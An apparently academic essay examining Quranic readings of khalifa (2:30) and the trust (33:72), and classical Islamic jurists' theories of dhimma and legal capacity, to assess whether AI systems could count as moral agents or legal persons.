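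Hamka, from Indonesia, first lists several meanings of khalifa, including Muhammad's successor in government and children who replace their parents. But he takes Quran 2:30 to mean that God appointed humans to carry out his commands and regulate the universe. The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb believes that God has handed the earth over to humankind, with material things as its servants.

All four explain the appointment by what humans can know. Shirazi sees the teaching of the names as a sign that humans are fit to govern. Mughniyya thinks God answered the angels by revealing that humans have a capacity for science that the angels lack. Hamka considers reason and knowledge the basic requirement for being khalifa, and Qutb assigns the vicegerency "to the human mind and to human knowledge". Afif and Setiawan object that having reason does not imply a right to rule, because God could give someone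 reason without that right. They prefer to understand khalifa as a set of responsibilities that humans share with the rest of creation.

Their objection is good, but their history is less secure. They chose these four as examples of an activist and revivalist strand of commentary, and say that the four do not represent modern exegesis as a whole. They also attribute much of this reading to Muslims' encounter with Western ideas about the human subject, often under colonial rule. Yet Muslim mystics had given the human being a cosmic rank long before. Ibn Arabi, who died in 1240, was the first to use the phrase "the Perfect Man" for such a doctrine, according to *The Perfect Man in Islam*, an essay by the Egyptian scholar Nasr Abu Zaid. Abu Zaid connects the Sufi idea with two details of 2:30–31, the deputy on earth and the names that God taught to Adam. Modern commentators therefore did not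 need Descartes for the idea of a cosmic deputy. Giving the position to everybody seems newer, since Hamka's readers are khalifa simply by being human, while a Sufi became the Perfect Man only after long spiritual development, if at all.

The idea also spread for practical reasons. Turkey abolished the Ottoman caliphate in 1924, and writers like Qutb and Hamka addressed Muslims who had no caliph to act for them. If every Muslim is a khalifa, every Muslim is responsible for building a just society. Johnston (2010), in *Earth, Empire and Sacred Text*, compares recent readings of 2:30 by Mawdudi, two leaders of Hamas and several liberal authors, and finds that they share a renewed sense of human dignity but little else. Environmentalists also use the idea, though Afif and Setiawan blame it for the exploitation of nature. An essay in Critical Muslim describes the statement that humanity is God's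 vicegerent, and therefore nature's steward, as one of the main rallying cries of the environmental movement in the Islamic world.

### Can God have a deputy?

The Sudanese scholar Jaafar Sheikh Idris discussed the modern doctrine in a 1990 article, *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, and Afif and Setiawan list him among the scholars who have challenged it. The dispute is partly about theology. Ibn al-Athir, a lexicographer who died in 1210, defined a khalifa as someone who takes the place of a person who has gone. If that is right, it is hard to see how God could have a khalifa. A king needs a deputy in a distant province because he can't be there himself, but in Islamic belief God never leaves, dies or loses track of what is happening.

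*Imam al-Mahdi, the Khalifah of Allah* replies that God is king of the heavens and the earth but does not physically rule on earth, and "instead appoints certain people to act for Him". A deputy then reflects how God chooses to govern and need not imply that God is absent. This answer is reasonable and fits David well, but it defends a narrower claim than the modern one that all humans are God's deputies. The text is about the Mahdi, the awaited Imam of Shia belief, and extends the role only to "certain people".

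The conversation in 2:30–34 is better evidence for a deputyship that belongs to humankind. After raising the subject of bloodshed, the angels mention their own praise of God, which would be strange if God had only told them that new inhabitants were coming. It sounds more like a complaint about being passed over for a position. The *Tafsir al-Jalalayn* reads it that way, adding that the angels considered themselves worthier of the position.

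The angels' protest can also count against deputyship. An islam.wiki essay on the word khalifa argues that their protest would be odd if God had announced someone to govern with his authority, since his representatives should not spread corruption. However, God warns David against following desire in the verse that makes him a khalifa, so a khalifa can evidently go wrong. Human rulers have also often had deputies who robbed the people they were supposed to protect.

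The naming scene favours deputyship more clearly. A successor to the jinn would not need any particular knowledge, while a deputy might well need to show fitness for the post. If the names are those of Adam's descendants, as Hussain reads them, the scene is less like a test for office.

Aryan and Mostashreq (2025), in *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God*, add two arguments from the Shia side. They think the wording of 2:30 is general enough to cover humans as such, and that a deputy's attributes must resemble those of the one he stands for. The argument from resemblance explains why God would give knowledge to his deputy, but it assumes that *khalifa* means "deputy". It is also in tension with the argument from generality, because people resemble God's knowledge and justice to very different degrees. *The Representative Of Allah On Earth* seems to acknowledge this when it calls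 being God's representative the highest perfection that a person "may reach", which implies that many people do not reach it.

The Quran's other uses of khalifa mostly support "successor", perhaps one with power, while the story of Adam and the angels gives "deputy" some support that the dictionary does not. There is a respectable case that humankind is God's deputy, but it has to rest on that story and on later theology, because the word alone is not enough to establish it.

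### What the argument about AI would lose

If khalifa in 2:30 means only "successor", the verse no longer supports the argument. God would have told the angels that humans were going to live where the jinn had lived, or that one human generation would follow another. Neither gives humans an appointment that a machine lacks. Coming after someone is also not unique to humans, and the word does not imply that nobody will come after them. The argument would still be valid, and a writer could try to support steps 4 and 5 from 33:72 without mentioning khalifa.

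Reading khalifa as "successor" would also break the connection between the two passages. Mawdudi could equate the trust with khilafa because he understood khilafa as an office under God. Succeeding the jinn is not an office, and it is hard to see why the mountains would have feared it as they feared the trust.

The claim that AI can only be a tool of human stewardship would be weakened more, because it requires humans to have some authority over the earth, and 2:30 would not give them any. A writer would have to find that authority elsewhere, perhaps in the verses on taskhir, where God makes things in the heavens and the earth serviceable to humans.

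Human accountability does not depend on how khalifa is translated. In 10:14 God makes people successors to see how they will act, and 6:165 also mentions a test. A Muslim who rejects deputyship can therefore still believe that engineers will answer to God for what they build. But the fact that humans are tested does not by itself show whether anything else could be.

Step 2 can still fail if khalifa is translated as "deputy". If the deputy is a ruler who applies God's law, most people have never been God's deputies. A baker in thirteenth-century Cairo was not one, but he was still a moral agent, since he had to fast in Ramadan and sinned if he sold short weight. So a machine's not being a khalifa in that sense would not show that it can't be a moral agent. The same problem arises if the deputy is the Perfect Man or an Imam.

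Only the modern version, in which every human being is God's deputy, matches step 2 as it stands. The commentators in Afif and Setiawan's study justify that version by pointing to human reason and knowledge. Anyone who follows Hamka in making these the requirement for being khalifa has to explain why a machine that had both would not qualify. One answer is that God appointed humans and did not appoint machines, but then machines are excluded only by the lack of an appointment, and not by the reasons Hamka and Qutb give for appointing humans.

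## Whether the verses exclude every other creature

Step 3 of the argument about AI is that only the human being bore the trust. Quran 33:72 names three things that declined it and one that took it on, but the word "only" does not appear. Suppose a town council announces that three people turned down a post and a fourth accepted it. This rules out anyone else holding the post if it is mayor, but not if it is volunteer firefighter, because a town can have many of those. On the most common reading, the trust consists of duties to God, which any number of beings can have at once.

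### The jinn

The Quran describes beings other than humans who have duties. In Islamic belief, God made jinn from smokeless fire, and people normally cannot see them. Malik (2025), in *Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī on the Existence and Nature of the Jinn*, describes them as accountable moral agents with free will, like humans. In 51:56 God says that he created jinn and humankind only to worship him, and in 55:33 he addresses both together. In chapter 72 a group of jinn hear the Quran and believe in it. They admit that some jinn have gone astray, and the chapter threatens those jinn with hell.

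If jinn bear the trust, humans are not its only bearers and step 3 is false. If jinn do not bear it, a being can have duties, break them and go to hell for it without bearing the trust, so step 4, which makes the trust a condition of moral agency, is false.

An ordinary reader raised the same problem in Ask Ghamidi's *Quran 33:72* (2020), a forum thread. The reader took the trust to be free will and asked whether the verse denies it to jinn. A moderator answered that the verse is not about jinn. This is a sensible reply, but accepting it means giving up step 3, because a verse that is not about jinn cannot show that they lack the trust. The verse is not about machines either, so it cannot show that they lack the trust.

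In *Surah Al-Ahzaab (33)*, the Pakistani exegete Kilani addresses the objection. He accepts that there are two responsible creations, humans and jinn, and explains that the verse mentions only humans because God gave them a capacity that jinn lack. He therefore includes the jinn "only by extension, not originally". Humans still come first on this reading, but they are not the only bearers of the trust, since jinn bear it too. Kilani would also need to explain why the extension stops at jinn.

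He does not name the missing capacity. In his version of the scene, God offers will, choice, intellect and discernment, and jinn must have all of these if they are responsible. He may mean the capacity to be God's khalifa, since he identifies the trust with the burden of vicegerency. A reader who agreed could go further than Kilani and say jinn do not bear the trust at all. That would keep humans unique but undermine step 4, because jinn would still be moral agents.

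The story in which angels drove away the corrupt jinn who lived on earth before Adam makes it harder to accept that the human trust extends to jinn. If this was a punishment, jinn were answerable before any humans existed. Kilani could reply that humankind accepted the trust in an existence before this life, and that this came before the jinn as well. The verse allows for that possibility but doesn't suggest it.

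Enlarging the group that refused the trust does not help the case for excluding other creatures. Tlili (2012) notes in *Animals in the Qur’an* that some readers take "the heavens and the earth" to include their inhabitants, so all of creation except humans may have declined. On that reading, jinn would have refused the trust but still have duties.

The simplest repair is to drop the claim that only humans bear the trust and say that it belongs to whichever beings revelation places under obligation, namely humans and jinn. The argument about AI can still work after this change, but a writer can no longer infer that a machine lacks the trust simply because it is not human, and has to argue that revelation does not cover machines.

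### What the refusal implies

Al-Shinqiti, a twentieth-century exegete from Mauritania, insisted that the offer and the refusal really happened. His rule was that nobody may abandon the plain sense of a text without proof. IslamQA quotes his explanation that God gave the heavens, the earth and the mountains an understanding whose nature only God knows. Al-Qahwaji (2024) sets out his evidence in *The Elected from the words of the elite*, a survey of exegetes in Arabic. In the Quran, some stones fall from fear of God (2:74), the mountains glorify God with David (21:79), and everything praises God in ways that people do not understand (17:44). His evidence also includes reports that a palm trunk moaned when Muhammad stopped leaning on it to preach, and that a stone in Mecca used to greet him.

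If he is right, the mountains understood God's offer, foresaw a punishment and chose to avoid it, all without bearing the trust. Al-Razi even gives their choice a moral character. According to al-Qahwaji, he contrasts it with the refusal of Iblis to bow to Adam. The mountains turned down an offer because they thought themselves too small, while Iblis disobeyed a command out of pride. *The Arrogant Refusal of Iblīs* draws the same contrast and adds that the heavens and the earth are apparently not under obligation, while Iblis can be.

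The mountains seem to have had part of moral agency, because they acted well in showing humility, though they did not have to answer for it. A writer who takes the scene literally therefore cannot say that whatever lacks the trust also lacks understanding and choice, only that it is not answerable to God in the way humans are. The *Tafsir al-Jalalayn* weakens this point a little, because in its account God creates the mountains' comprehension for the occasion and may have withdrawn it afterwards. Al-Shinqiti's example of the moaning palm trunk suggests a more permanent comprehension.

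Adam too must have had some agency before he bore the trust, because nobody can accept an obligation without first being able to understand it and agree to it.

This causes difficulty for anyone who thinks the trust is free choice itself. Al-Sha'rawi, a popular twentieth-century Egyptian preacher whom al-Qahwaji also quotes, held that everything except the human being declined the freedom to obey or disobey, for fear of failing when the time came. Choosing not to have a choice need not be circular. A woman can give a friend her car keys before a party so that she cannot decide to drive home later. But she can do this only because she is able to choose when she hands over the keys, and the mountains would also have had to be able to choose when they declined.

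None of this follows if the offer is a figure of speech, as many later commentators thought. Al-Qurtubi reports that al-Qaffal, a tenth-century scholar, took the verse as a parable. On this reading, the law would be too heavy even for the heavens and the earth, large as they are, if they could be subject to it. Al-Qaffal compared the verse to 59:21, where a mountain would split from fear of God if he sent the Quran down on it, and God says outright that this is a parable.

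Ibn Ashur held that God placed the trust in human beings because they were suited to it, and that the verse pictures this as if someone had offered a thing to several people and one of them had taken it. On this reading, God never considered a row of candidates. The verse compares humans with three large inanimate things, and it would be odd to treat that comparison as a survey of everything that could ever exist.

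In a note on al-quran.info, Yusuf Ali says the heavens, the earth and the mountains are unfit for the trust because they have no will of their own. When a mountain shakes in an earthquake, the cause is movement in the earth's crust, not the mountain's will. Shah Abdul Qadir, an early translator of the Quran into Urdu, thought that keeping a trust means restraining one's own desire. In his view, the sky desires only to revolve and the earth only to stay still, so neither has anything to restrain, whereas humans want things that God forbids. Both explanations exclude mountains because mountains lack a will or desires that need restraining. Jinn have both, and neither explanation shows that no other creature could have them.

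### Whether the trust makes humans superior

Tlili, who teaches at the University of Florida, studied the Quran's treatment of animals through the commentaries of al-Tabari, al-Razi, al-Qurtubi and Ibn Kathir. She grants that God seems to have given the trust only to humans, but she does not think it was a privilege. The heavens, the earth and the mountains were more powerful than Adam and still saw that the burden was too heavy, so she thinks they were wiser to refuse it.

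Tlili gives much weight to the words "unjust" and "ignorant". Toshihiko Izutsu, a Japanese scholar of the Quran's vocabulary, traced "unjust" to the idea of putting something in the wrong place and "ignorant" to the recklessness of a man who cannot control his temper. She concludes that the verse presents humans as unfit for the trust, and that the creatures that declined it were perhaps "even more Muslim", in the literal sense of surrendering to God.

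Tlili's main opponent here is Fazlur Rahman, a modernist scholar who understood the trust as the human mission to create a moral order on earth. He considered humans unique because God gave them free choice for this purpose. He also thought that the Quran rebukes them "tenderly", but Tlili finds no tenderness in the rebuke.

She treats khalifa similarly, taking it to mean a successor and pointing out that God can replace successors too. In 5:54 he warns even believers that he could bring another people in their place. If a people can lose its position through disobedience, holding that position does not show that it is a better kind of creature.

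The most difficult verse for Tlili is 17:70, where God says that he honoured the children of Adam and favoured them over many of those he created. She argues that the verb for "favoured" means giving someone more, without implying that the recipient is better. Al-Qurtubi had already pointed out that horses are faster than people, elephants stronger, lions braver and roosters more generous, but he thought reason sets humans apart because taklif depends on it and people can use it to know God. Tlili answers that most people, as al-Qurtubi admits, do not use reason properly, while the verse speaks of all Adam's children. She applies the same approach to livestock. Archer explains in his review, *George Archer on Sarra Tlili's Animals in the Qur'an*, that the service animals give people need not make either group superior, since on her account the animals ultimately serve God.

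This is a good answer to human pride, but it weakens the argument about AI much less. Step 3 requires the trust to be exclusive, but not to be an honour. Even if humans were foolish to accept the trust after others refused it, they would still be the only ones who hold it.

Tlili's reading of the rebuke also seems too severe. A word's root meaning is a poor guide to what it means in a particular sentence, and if humans were simply the wrong place for the trust, the next verse's promise of mercy to believers would be hard to explain. The mountains avoided the risk of punishment but gave up the reward. Tlili distinguishes status God confers from status a creature earns, and the trust gives humans a way to earn status. She would reply that other creatures earn God's pleasure by worshipping him in their own ways. That is fair, but it does not make humans worse off than mountains.

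Her work on animals bears more directly on step 4. Many exegetes think that God will give animals their due on judgment day before turning them to dust. Tlili also finds that al-Tabari, al-Qurtubi and Ibn Kathir credited animals with a significant degree of morality and accountability when commenting on verses about them. If a ram answers for goring another ram, it does so without having accepted any trust. This evidence is weaker than that of the jinn, because the same exegetes returned to conventional views of animals in other passages and never reconciled the two positions. Al-Qurtubi, for instance, quotes a saying in which God spares sinners for the sake of pious people, grazing beasts and suckling infants, which suggests that beasts are as innocent as babies.

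### Things that did not exist at the offer

No computer could have accepted the trust, because there were no computers, but this proves less than it seems to. People normally infer something from silence only when they would have expected a mention, and nobody in seventh-century Arabia would have expected the verse to mention computers. Similarly, if penicillin is missing from a list of a patient's allergies from 1990, that is good evidence that she could take it, but the list is no evidence about a drug invented in 2010.

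The argument is stronger if all human souls accepted the trust before this life, since no machine was among them. Kilani takes this view and says they accepted it in the covenant of 7:172. But he also says the jinn are under the trust, although he describes the covenant as one with human souls. So even on his account, a creature can come under the trust without having taken part in that covenant.

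The earth's refusal of the trust evidently does not extend to everything made from it, since God made Adam from black mud, according to 15:26, and Adam accepted the trust. Computer chips consist largely of silicon, which comes from sand, but that does not by itself show that machines share in the earth's refusal.

The claim that God did not give machines the trust also differs from the claim that he could not. On Tabataba'i's reading, the heavens have no capacity for the trust, which suggests that they, at least, could not have received it. On the literal reading, God offered the trust to the mountains, and if the offer was sincere, a mountain could have borne it. It would then be strange to hold that God could have made a mountain responsible but could never do the same for a machine.

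Theologians disagreed about what such an act would require, and debated part of the question by discussing jinn. In Malik's reconstruction of al-Razi's survey, Ash'ari theologians held that life and agency do not depend on any particular bodily structure, and their Mu'tazilite rivals disagreed. Al-Razi rejected the Mu'tazilite view and had most sympathy for the Ash'ari one, but he left open two others, one of which was that jinn are not bodies at all.

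On the Ash'ari position, God could give life and agency to a machine made of metal and silicon, but an engineer could not produce them just by finding the right design. A Mu'tazilite would ask whether the machine has the kind of structure that life needs. Neither position rules out in principle that God could place an artefact under obligation.

God could do this, but that is no evidence that he has. A Muslim would normally expect to learn of such a thing from revelation, and 33:40 calls Muhammad the seal of the prophets, which Muslims understand to mean that no later prophet will bring a new scripture. So nobody can expect a new verse that names machines, and a jurist who wanted to include them would have to argue from general wording in existing texts. Until someone makes that case, the lack of any evidence that AI systems bear the trust gives a Muslim good reason to believe that they do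 not. This reason does not depend on the mention of mountains in 33:72, the verse of the trust.

### What people owe to creatures without the trust

Even if AI systems do not bear the trust, it does not follow that people may treat them however they like. Most Muslims would say that animals do not bear the trust either, yet Islamic law imposes many duties towards them. Scolart (2026), in *The Legal Status of Animals in Islamic Law*, finds no basis in classical jurisprudence for giving animals legal personality. Jurists nevertheless recognised an animal's right to drink, which they connected with a verse about a camel's turn at the water (91:13). Owners had to provide food, shelter and rest, avoid overloading their animals and let them mate. The market inspector could enforce these rules, and he also checked that butchers and blacksmiths did not cause undue suffering.

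The sayings of Muhammad that Scolart quotes suggest that these are duties to animals, not just duties about them. A woman goes to hell because she tied up a cat and neither fed it nor let it go and find food. God forgives a man who climbs down a well and fills his sock with water for a thirsty dog. When an ant bites a prophet and he has the whole colony burnt, God rebukes him for destroying a nation that glorified God. God's judgment in these stories depends on the cat's hunger, the dog's thirst and the ants' worship, and no one loses property. Scolart also gives some support for the view that the duties are only about animals, since the law generally treated an injury to an animal as a wrong against its owner, who received the compensation.

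Animals, then, have moral standing without the trust. Small children are not yet under taklif either, and nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to starve them. The cat and the dog have a claim on people because they can go hungry and thirsty. An AI system that could not suffer or be deprived of anything would have no such claim, but the reason would be that incapacity, not its failure to bear the trust.

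## How jurists derived legal personality from the trust

In Islamic law a baby can inherit money, own a house and owe a debt, even though God does not yet hold small children to any duty (they are not under taklif). Jurists had to explain how such a child could have rights and debts, and one of their answers starts from the trust in Quran 33:72. That answer is the most developed attempt to base legal personality on the verse, and some writers on AI now rely on it.

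In *İslam Hukukunda Kişi ve Kişilik (Zimmet) Kavramı*, Hacak (2023) finds two competing views in the classical works of legal theory about who is the subject of law, meaning who can have rights and duties. Some jurists said it was the mukallaf, and others said it was any human being, because every human being has dhimma.

### Reason as the qualification

Most of the jurists in Hacak's account chose the mukallaf. They thought of the law as God's address to people about their acts, and believed God would not address someone who cannot understand him. Al-Ghazali (died 1111), a jurist and theologian of the Shafi'i school, thought it absurd for God to say "understand!" to a being that can't. On this theory, reason makes someone a subject of law.

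Reason is hard to measure and varies from person to person, so jurists took puberty as an outward sign of it. *The Concept of Al-'Ahliyyah and Takyif Fiqhiyy for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and Hamdan, 2024) reports that jurists looked for the physical signs of puberty or a set age, fifteen for the Shafi'is and seventeen for the Hanafis. Some jurists also required good sense in handling money.

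Infants, people with severe mental illness and unconscious people fail this test, yet every school of law gave them some rights and debts. The Shafi'is even levied zakat, the yearly alms, on a child whose wealth passed the threshold.

Al-Baqillani (died 1013), an Ash'ari theologian, argued that these cases do not show that a child is under taklif. He said that the duty to pay a child's zakat falls on the guardian, and that people had to make good any damage they caused even before God revealed any law, when there was no taklif. Hacak replies that an Ash'ari cannot make the argument about damage, because Ash'aris hold that there were no legal rulings before revelation.

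### Al-Dabusi's covenant

Abu Zayd al-Dabusi, a Hanafi jurist who died in 1039, drew the opposite conclusion from the same cases. He reasoned that if infants have rights and debts, the subject of law must be whoever has dhimma, not the mukallaf. Later Hanafis defined dhimma as a quality that makes a human being fit for rights and duties.

Jurists already used the word dhimma in a narrower sense. If a farmer owed a merchant ten sacks of wheat, but no particular ten sacks, they said the debt sat in the farmer's dhimma until he delivered the wheat. Al-Dabusi used the word for the more basic quality that makes someone a person in law, which is what allows the farmer to carry the debt. The word also has a moral sense in everyday speech. Güleçyüz mentions that Egyptians say a man "does not have dhimma" when he breaks his promises. In al-Dabusi's sense, such a man still has dhimma, because without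 it he could not owe anyone anything.

Al-Dabusi then used the Quran to explain where this quality comes from. In 7:172 God brings Adam's descendants out of their forebears' loins and asks, "Am I not your Lord?" They testify that he is. Al-Dabusi combined this covenant with humanity's acceptance of the trust in 33:72. In his account, human beings made an agreement with God and took on responsibility, which sets them apart from other living things and makes them able to have rights and duties. Some modern scholars call this a theory of a "metaphysical contract".

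The word dhimma supports this reading, since it can also mean a pact. Muslim states used it for the agreement that allowed non-Muslims from abroad to settle in their territory. The agreement gave such a foreigner, who previously had no standing in the state's law, both rights and duties. Hacak thinks al-Dabusi probably had this agreement in mind as a model for the covenant between God and humankind.

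Al-Dabusi's followers distinguish two capacities. The capacity to hold rights and duties (ahliyyat al-wujub) comes with dhimma, so everyone has it from live birth until death. The capacity to act (ahliyyat al-ada) is the ability to do things that the law treats as valid, such as making a contract or performing a prayer. A newborn has none of this capacity, a child who has reached the age of discernment, at about seven, has part of it, and a sane adult has all of it. The child can accept a gift, because it only benefits her, but any gift she makes of her own money is void.

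If rights and duties come from God's address, and God addresses only those who can understand, it is unclear how an infant could have any. Al-Dabusi answered that a duty arises from a cause that God has appointed for it. God's command is separate, and requires only those who can understand it to carry out a duty they already have. Similarly, someone who borrows money in January and must repay it in March is a debtor in February, although nobody can yet demand the money.

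### An infant, a jar and an inheritance

Suppose a one-year-old girl knocks over a neighbour's jar worth five dirhams, and in the same week inherits a hundred dirhams from her grandmother.

On al-Dabusi's theory, the hundred dirhams belong to her, and so does the debt of five dirhams caused by breaking the jar. She has the capacity to hold rights and duties but not the capacity to act, so her guardian pays the neighbour out of her money and she keeps ninety-five. If her grandmother had left her nothing, the debt would have stayed in her dhimma until it could be paid. She owes the debt even though she has not sinned.

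If only the mukallaf is a subject of law, God's rulings apply to the girl only through her guardian. He must make sure the neighbour gets five dirhams and look after the hundred. The neighbour may notice no difference, but it is hard to say whose debt it was. The girl cannot be the debtor, because she is not a subject of law, and the guardian did not break anything. It is also hard to say what makes the hundred dirhams hers and not his.

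Al-Urmawi, who defended the majority view, answered that a guardian compensates for damage done by a child just as an owner compensates for damage done by an animal. The law attaches consequences to the animal's actions, but this does not make the animal a mukallaf.

Hacak thinks the comparison fails because an animal is never a debtor. If a cow tramples a garden, the cow's owner owes the money, whereas a child who breaks a jar owes it herself. She can also own property and have debtors of her own. Hacak's argument seems right if the debt really is the child's. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (Al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, write that the child is not responsible for financial damage and that the guardian might be. If they were right, al-Urmawi's comparison would look much stronger. But Yunos and colleagues agree with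 Hacak, citing the eleventh-century Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi for the rule that an infant's own dhimma bears the cost of what the infant destroys.

### Jurists who rejected the theory

Al-Dabusi did not convince everyone, even in his own school. The Hanafi jurist Ala al-Din al-Samarqandi (died 1144) considered the capacity to hold rights and duties a useless concept. He said that the school's earlier masters agreed, but Hacak does not accept this description of the school. These critics held that a duty is always a duty to do something, so only someone who can understand and carry out the command can have one.

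Al-Sam'ani, a Shafi'i who wrote a refutation of al-Dabusi, argued that duties arise only from God's address, which is directed only to sane adults. As Hacak reads him, he added that the law follows the usual case and can disregard the rare case of people who have rights and debts without being mukallaf. Hacak finds this argument weak, and it is, because everyone starts life as an infant, so the case is not rare.

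The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi (died 1285) kept the word dhimma but defined it as something that exists in the mukallaf. On his definition, a baby in the cradle has no more dhimma than an animal does. Hacak objects that al-Dabusi developed the concept precisely to include the baby.

Al-Samarqandi's objection is the strongest of these, but it works better against some of al-Dabusi's examples than others. Al-Dabusi even said that when the time for prayer comes, an infant has a bare duty to pray, though no duty to perform the prayer. It is hard to see what the bare duty adds here. Al-Bazdawi (died 1089), another leading Hanafi, held the same view for a while and then gave it up. In the jar example, however, the bare duty determines whose money pays the neighbour, and whether a debt survives if there is no money yet.

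The jar example, however, works without the Quran. Jurists already agreed that infants inherit and that someone must pay for what they break, and al-Dabusi's distinction between the two capacities explains this whether or not one accepts his account of where dhimma comes from. Neither 7:172 nor 33:72 mentions property or debt. The verses give a religious reason for human beings' standing to readers who already accept that they have it, but are much weaker evidence that nothing else could have it.

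### What the two theories imply for a machine

The two theories both exclude AI systems, but for different reasons, and new evidence could affect only one of them.

If the subject of law is the mukallaf, a machine does not qualify because it lacks reason. People can investigate that claim about the machine's abilities, and writers already disagree about the facts. Sitiris and Busari say that a robot does not choose as a human does, because all its reasoning and decisions come from human programming. Yunos and colleagues report the contrary argument that it is too simple to say a robot only does what it was programmed to do, since it will act in ways its makers did not foresee.

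Unforeseen behaviour doesn't prove reason, since dogs surprise their owners too. Still, a jurist who excludes machines because they cannot understand a command would have to reconsider if a machine plainly could. He would also need an outward sign of reason other than puberty, which machines do not go through. A machine with reason would still be a mukallaf only if God had addressed it, but jurists would lose their usual ground for saying that God had not.

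If only those who have dhimma are subjects of law, a machine is not a subject of law, because it was not a party to the covenant. Passing a test of reasoning would not make it one.

Later Hanafis made this explicit. Al-Taftazani (died 1390), whom Yunos and colleagues quote, said that if a living thing other than a human being had reason but no dhimma, it would still have no duties or rights. His example is about as close as a medieval jurist could come to a machine that reasons as well as a person.

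Jinn also reason and have duties to God, although they are not human. Yunos and colleagues report a consensus that only humans have legal capacity and dhimma. This may be true of property and contracts, but it is too broad as a claim about every kind of duty.

They also argue that only humans can have capacity, because the people Muhammad exempted from full capacity are all human and an exception has to be of the same kind as the rule it qualifies. This does not follow, because the exemptions show only that these people would otherwise have full capacity. Similarly, if a bus company lets children under five travel free, that shows that it would otherwise charge them, but it may also charge for bicycles.

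Hacak's account also makes the contrast between the theories less sharp. According to Hacak, al-Dabusi's theory doesn't require mature reason, only being human and having the potential for reason. If that potential were the basis of dhimma, a machine that could acquire reason might have some claim to it. Al-Taftazani's example suggests that it is not the basis, since his imagined creature has actual reason but still has no dhimma.

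Al-Dabusi's theory therefore provides the strongest version of step 5 in the argument about AI, the claim that an AI system did not bear the trust. It also shows that a share in the trust is not enough for moral agency, since the girl who broke the jar has a share but nobody would blame her.

### Endowments and companies

Muslim courts and governments treat companies, as well as human beings, as owners and debtors, even though no company accepted a covenant with God before the world began.

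The modern company came to Muslim countries from Western law, and it divided jurists. Yunos and colleagues report that some twentieth-century jurists rejected artificial legal personality because their predecessors had tied dhimma to human beings. Others found precedents in classical law. The state has rights and duties distinct from those of the people in it. The public treasury and the waqf, or religious endowment, are also precedents. If someone endows a row of shops to support a hospital and the roof needs repair, the roofer's bill is a charge on the endowment, not a personal debt of the founder, the patients or the administrator.

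Hacak leaves companies out of his study, but he describes a case that suggests the same conclusion. A person's dhimma ends at death, so jurists attach a dead man's unpaid debts to the property he left, not to his heirs, and only up to the property's value. The debt survives, with limited liability, although the debtor no longer has dhimma. A government could perhaps use the same device to make a fund liable for a robot's debts without deciding whether the robot was a person.

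How far companies count against al-Dabusi's view depends on what legal personality is. Some legal theorists think only human beings are really persons, and calling a company a person is a useful fiction. Others think the law can make anything a person if society needs it to. Yunos and colleagues say the second view has prevailed in legislation since the early twentieth century.

A defender of al-Dabusi can accept that companies have a fictional dhimma and still use the covenant to explain why humans have a real one. But an AI system could have a fictional dhimma too. If the law can make anything a person, the covenant is no longer a condition of legal personality, and an AI system's absence from it does not determine whether a court may let the system own a bank account. On both views, the government could make an AI system a legal person, but this would not make it a moral agent, just as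 registering a shipping company does not make the company one.

Ashaari, Mohd Subri and colleagues (2026), in *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam*, object that AI, unlike a company, has no basis in human representation and no structure of responsibility that would allow it to hold rights and duties independently. This fairly describes most AI systems now. But a company has that structure because legislators require one, with directors, a register and accounts. Yunos and colleagues describe proposals to give robots a similar structure, with an entry in a register, property of their own and a human representative in court.

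### Capacity like a minor's

Several writers look for something between a tool and a full legal person. Yunos and colleagues consider three options for a robot: no capacity, like a stone or an animal; limited capacity; or full capacity, like a sane adult. They reject full capacity and think the first option fits Islamic law best, but they see no legal obstacle to the second in the future.

Their second option is not quite clear. They introduce it as the partial capacity to act that a child has after reaching discernment but before puberty. But when they explain it, they describe a different capacity, that of holding rights and duties, with property and an artificial personality like a company's. A robot with the partial capacity to act could make a contract that the law would recognise, while a robot with only the capacity to hold rights and duties could own money but, like the one-year-old,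 would need someone else to spend it.

They also suggest working out the details from the old rules about slaves, following an idea of Muhammad Ali al-Qari. The analogy is uncomfortable, and it doesn't fit al-Dabusi's theory. A slave is human and has dhimma from birth, so the law restricted a capacity the slave already had, whereas it would have to create one for a robot.

Sitiris and Busari find no convincing evidence that an AI robot resembles a human being closely enough to have natural capacity, but they think Islamic law has room for it as an artificial person. Their main reason is the maxim that everything is permitted unless a text expressly forbids it. They suggest that a robot might be like a minor with a guardian, or like a person under interdiction (hajr), whom a court has barred from dealing with property.

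Interdiction usually protects the person concerned or their creditors, but Hanafis also allowed it in the public interest. They would stop a mufti who endangered people's religion, an ignorant doctor who endangered their health, and a bankrupt who took money for transport he could not supply. This understandably appeals to people who worry about medical robots, but it cannot explain how a robot got legal capacity, because interdiction takes capacity away. The ignorant doctor can already own property and make contracts before anyone stops him.

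The comparison with a minor also loses much of its purpose when applied to a machine. The law lets a seven-year-old accept gifts but not make them because she has interests that a bad bargain would harm, and she will one day manage her own affairs. Unless a robot has interests of its own, its guardian would only be protecting its owner or the public, which lawmakers can do by regulating the owner.

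The idea of a middle status also appears outside Sunni jurisprudence and outside Malaysia, where both of these studies come from. Farajpour, Mahmoudi Moghadam and colleagues, in *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence*, compare Iranian and European Union law and suggest a "limited legal personality" for AI. They would combine it with clear rules on what producers, operators and supervising bodies are responsible for.

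### The Fiqh Academy and Resolution 258

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, is the most authoritative body to have taken up the question. Scholars from about twenty countries submitted 33 papers on AI to its session in Doha in May 2025, and Ashaari and colleagues have reviewed them all.

Eight of the papers deal mainly with legal capacity, and all eight deny that AI is a mukallaf, on the grounds that it lacks complete reason, free will and moral awareness. In the reviewers' summary, lacking these qualities also means that AI has no dhimma and neither of the two capacities. This conflates the two theories. On al-Dabusi's theory, lacking reason does not entail lacking dhimma, because otherwise infants, who also lack reason, could not inherit. To deny AI dhimma on this theory, a jurist has to appeal to the covenant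 or to the fact that AI is not human.

Ashaari and colleagues complain that most of the papers do not distinguish narrow AI, which does specific tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match human thinking in all areas and might even be conscious. The distinction ought to matter a great deal if reason is the test. But the reviewers say that even AGI would not be a mukallaf, because it would still be a human creation without a spirit (ruh) and outside taklif, so reason is apparently not their real test either.

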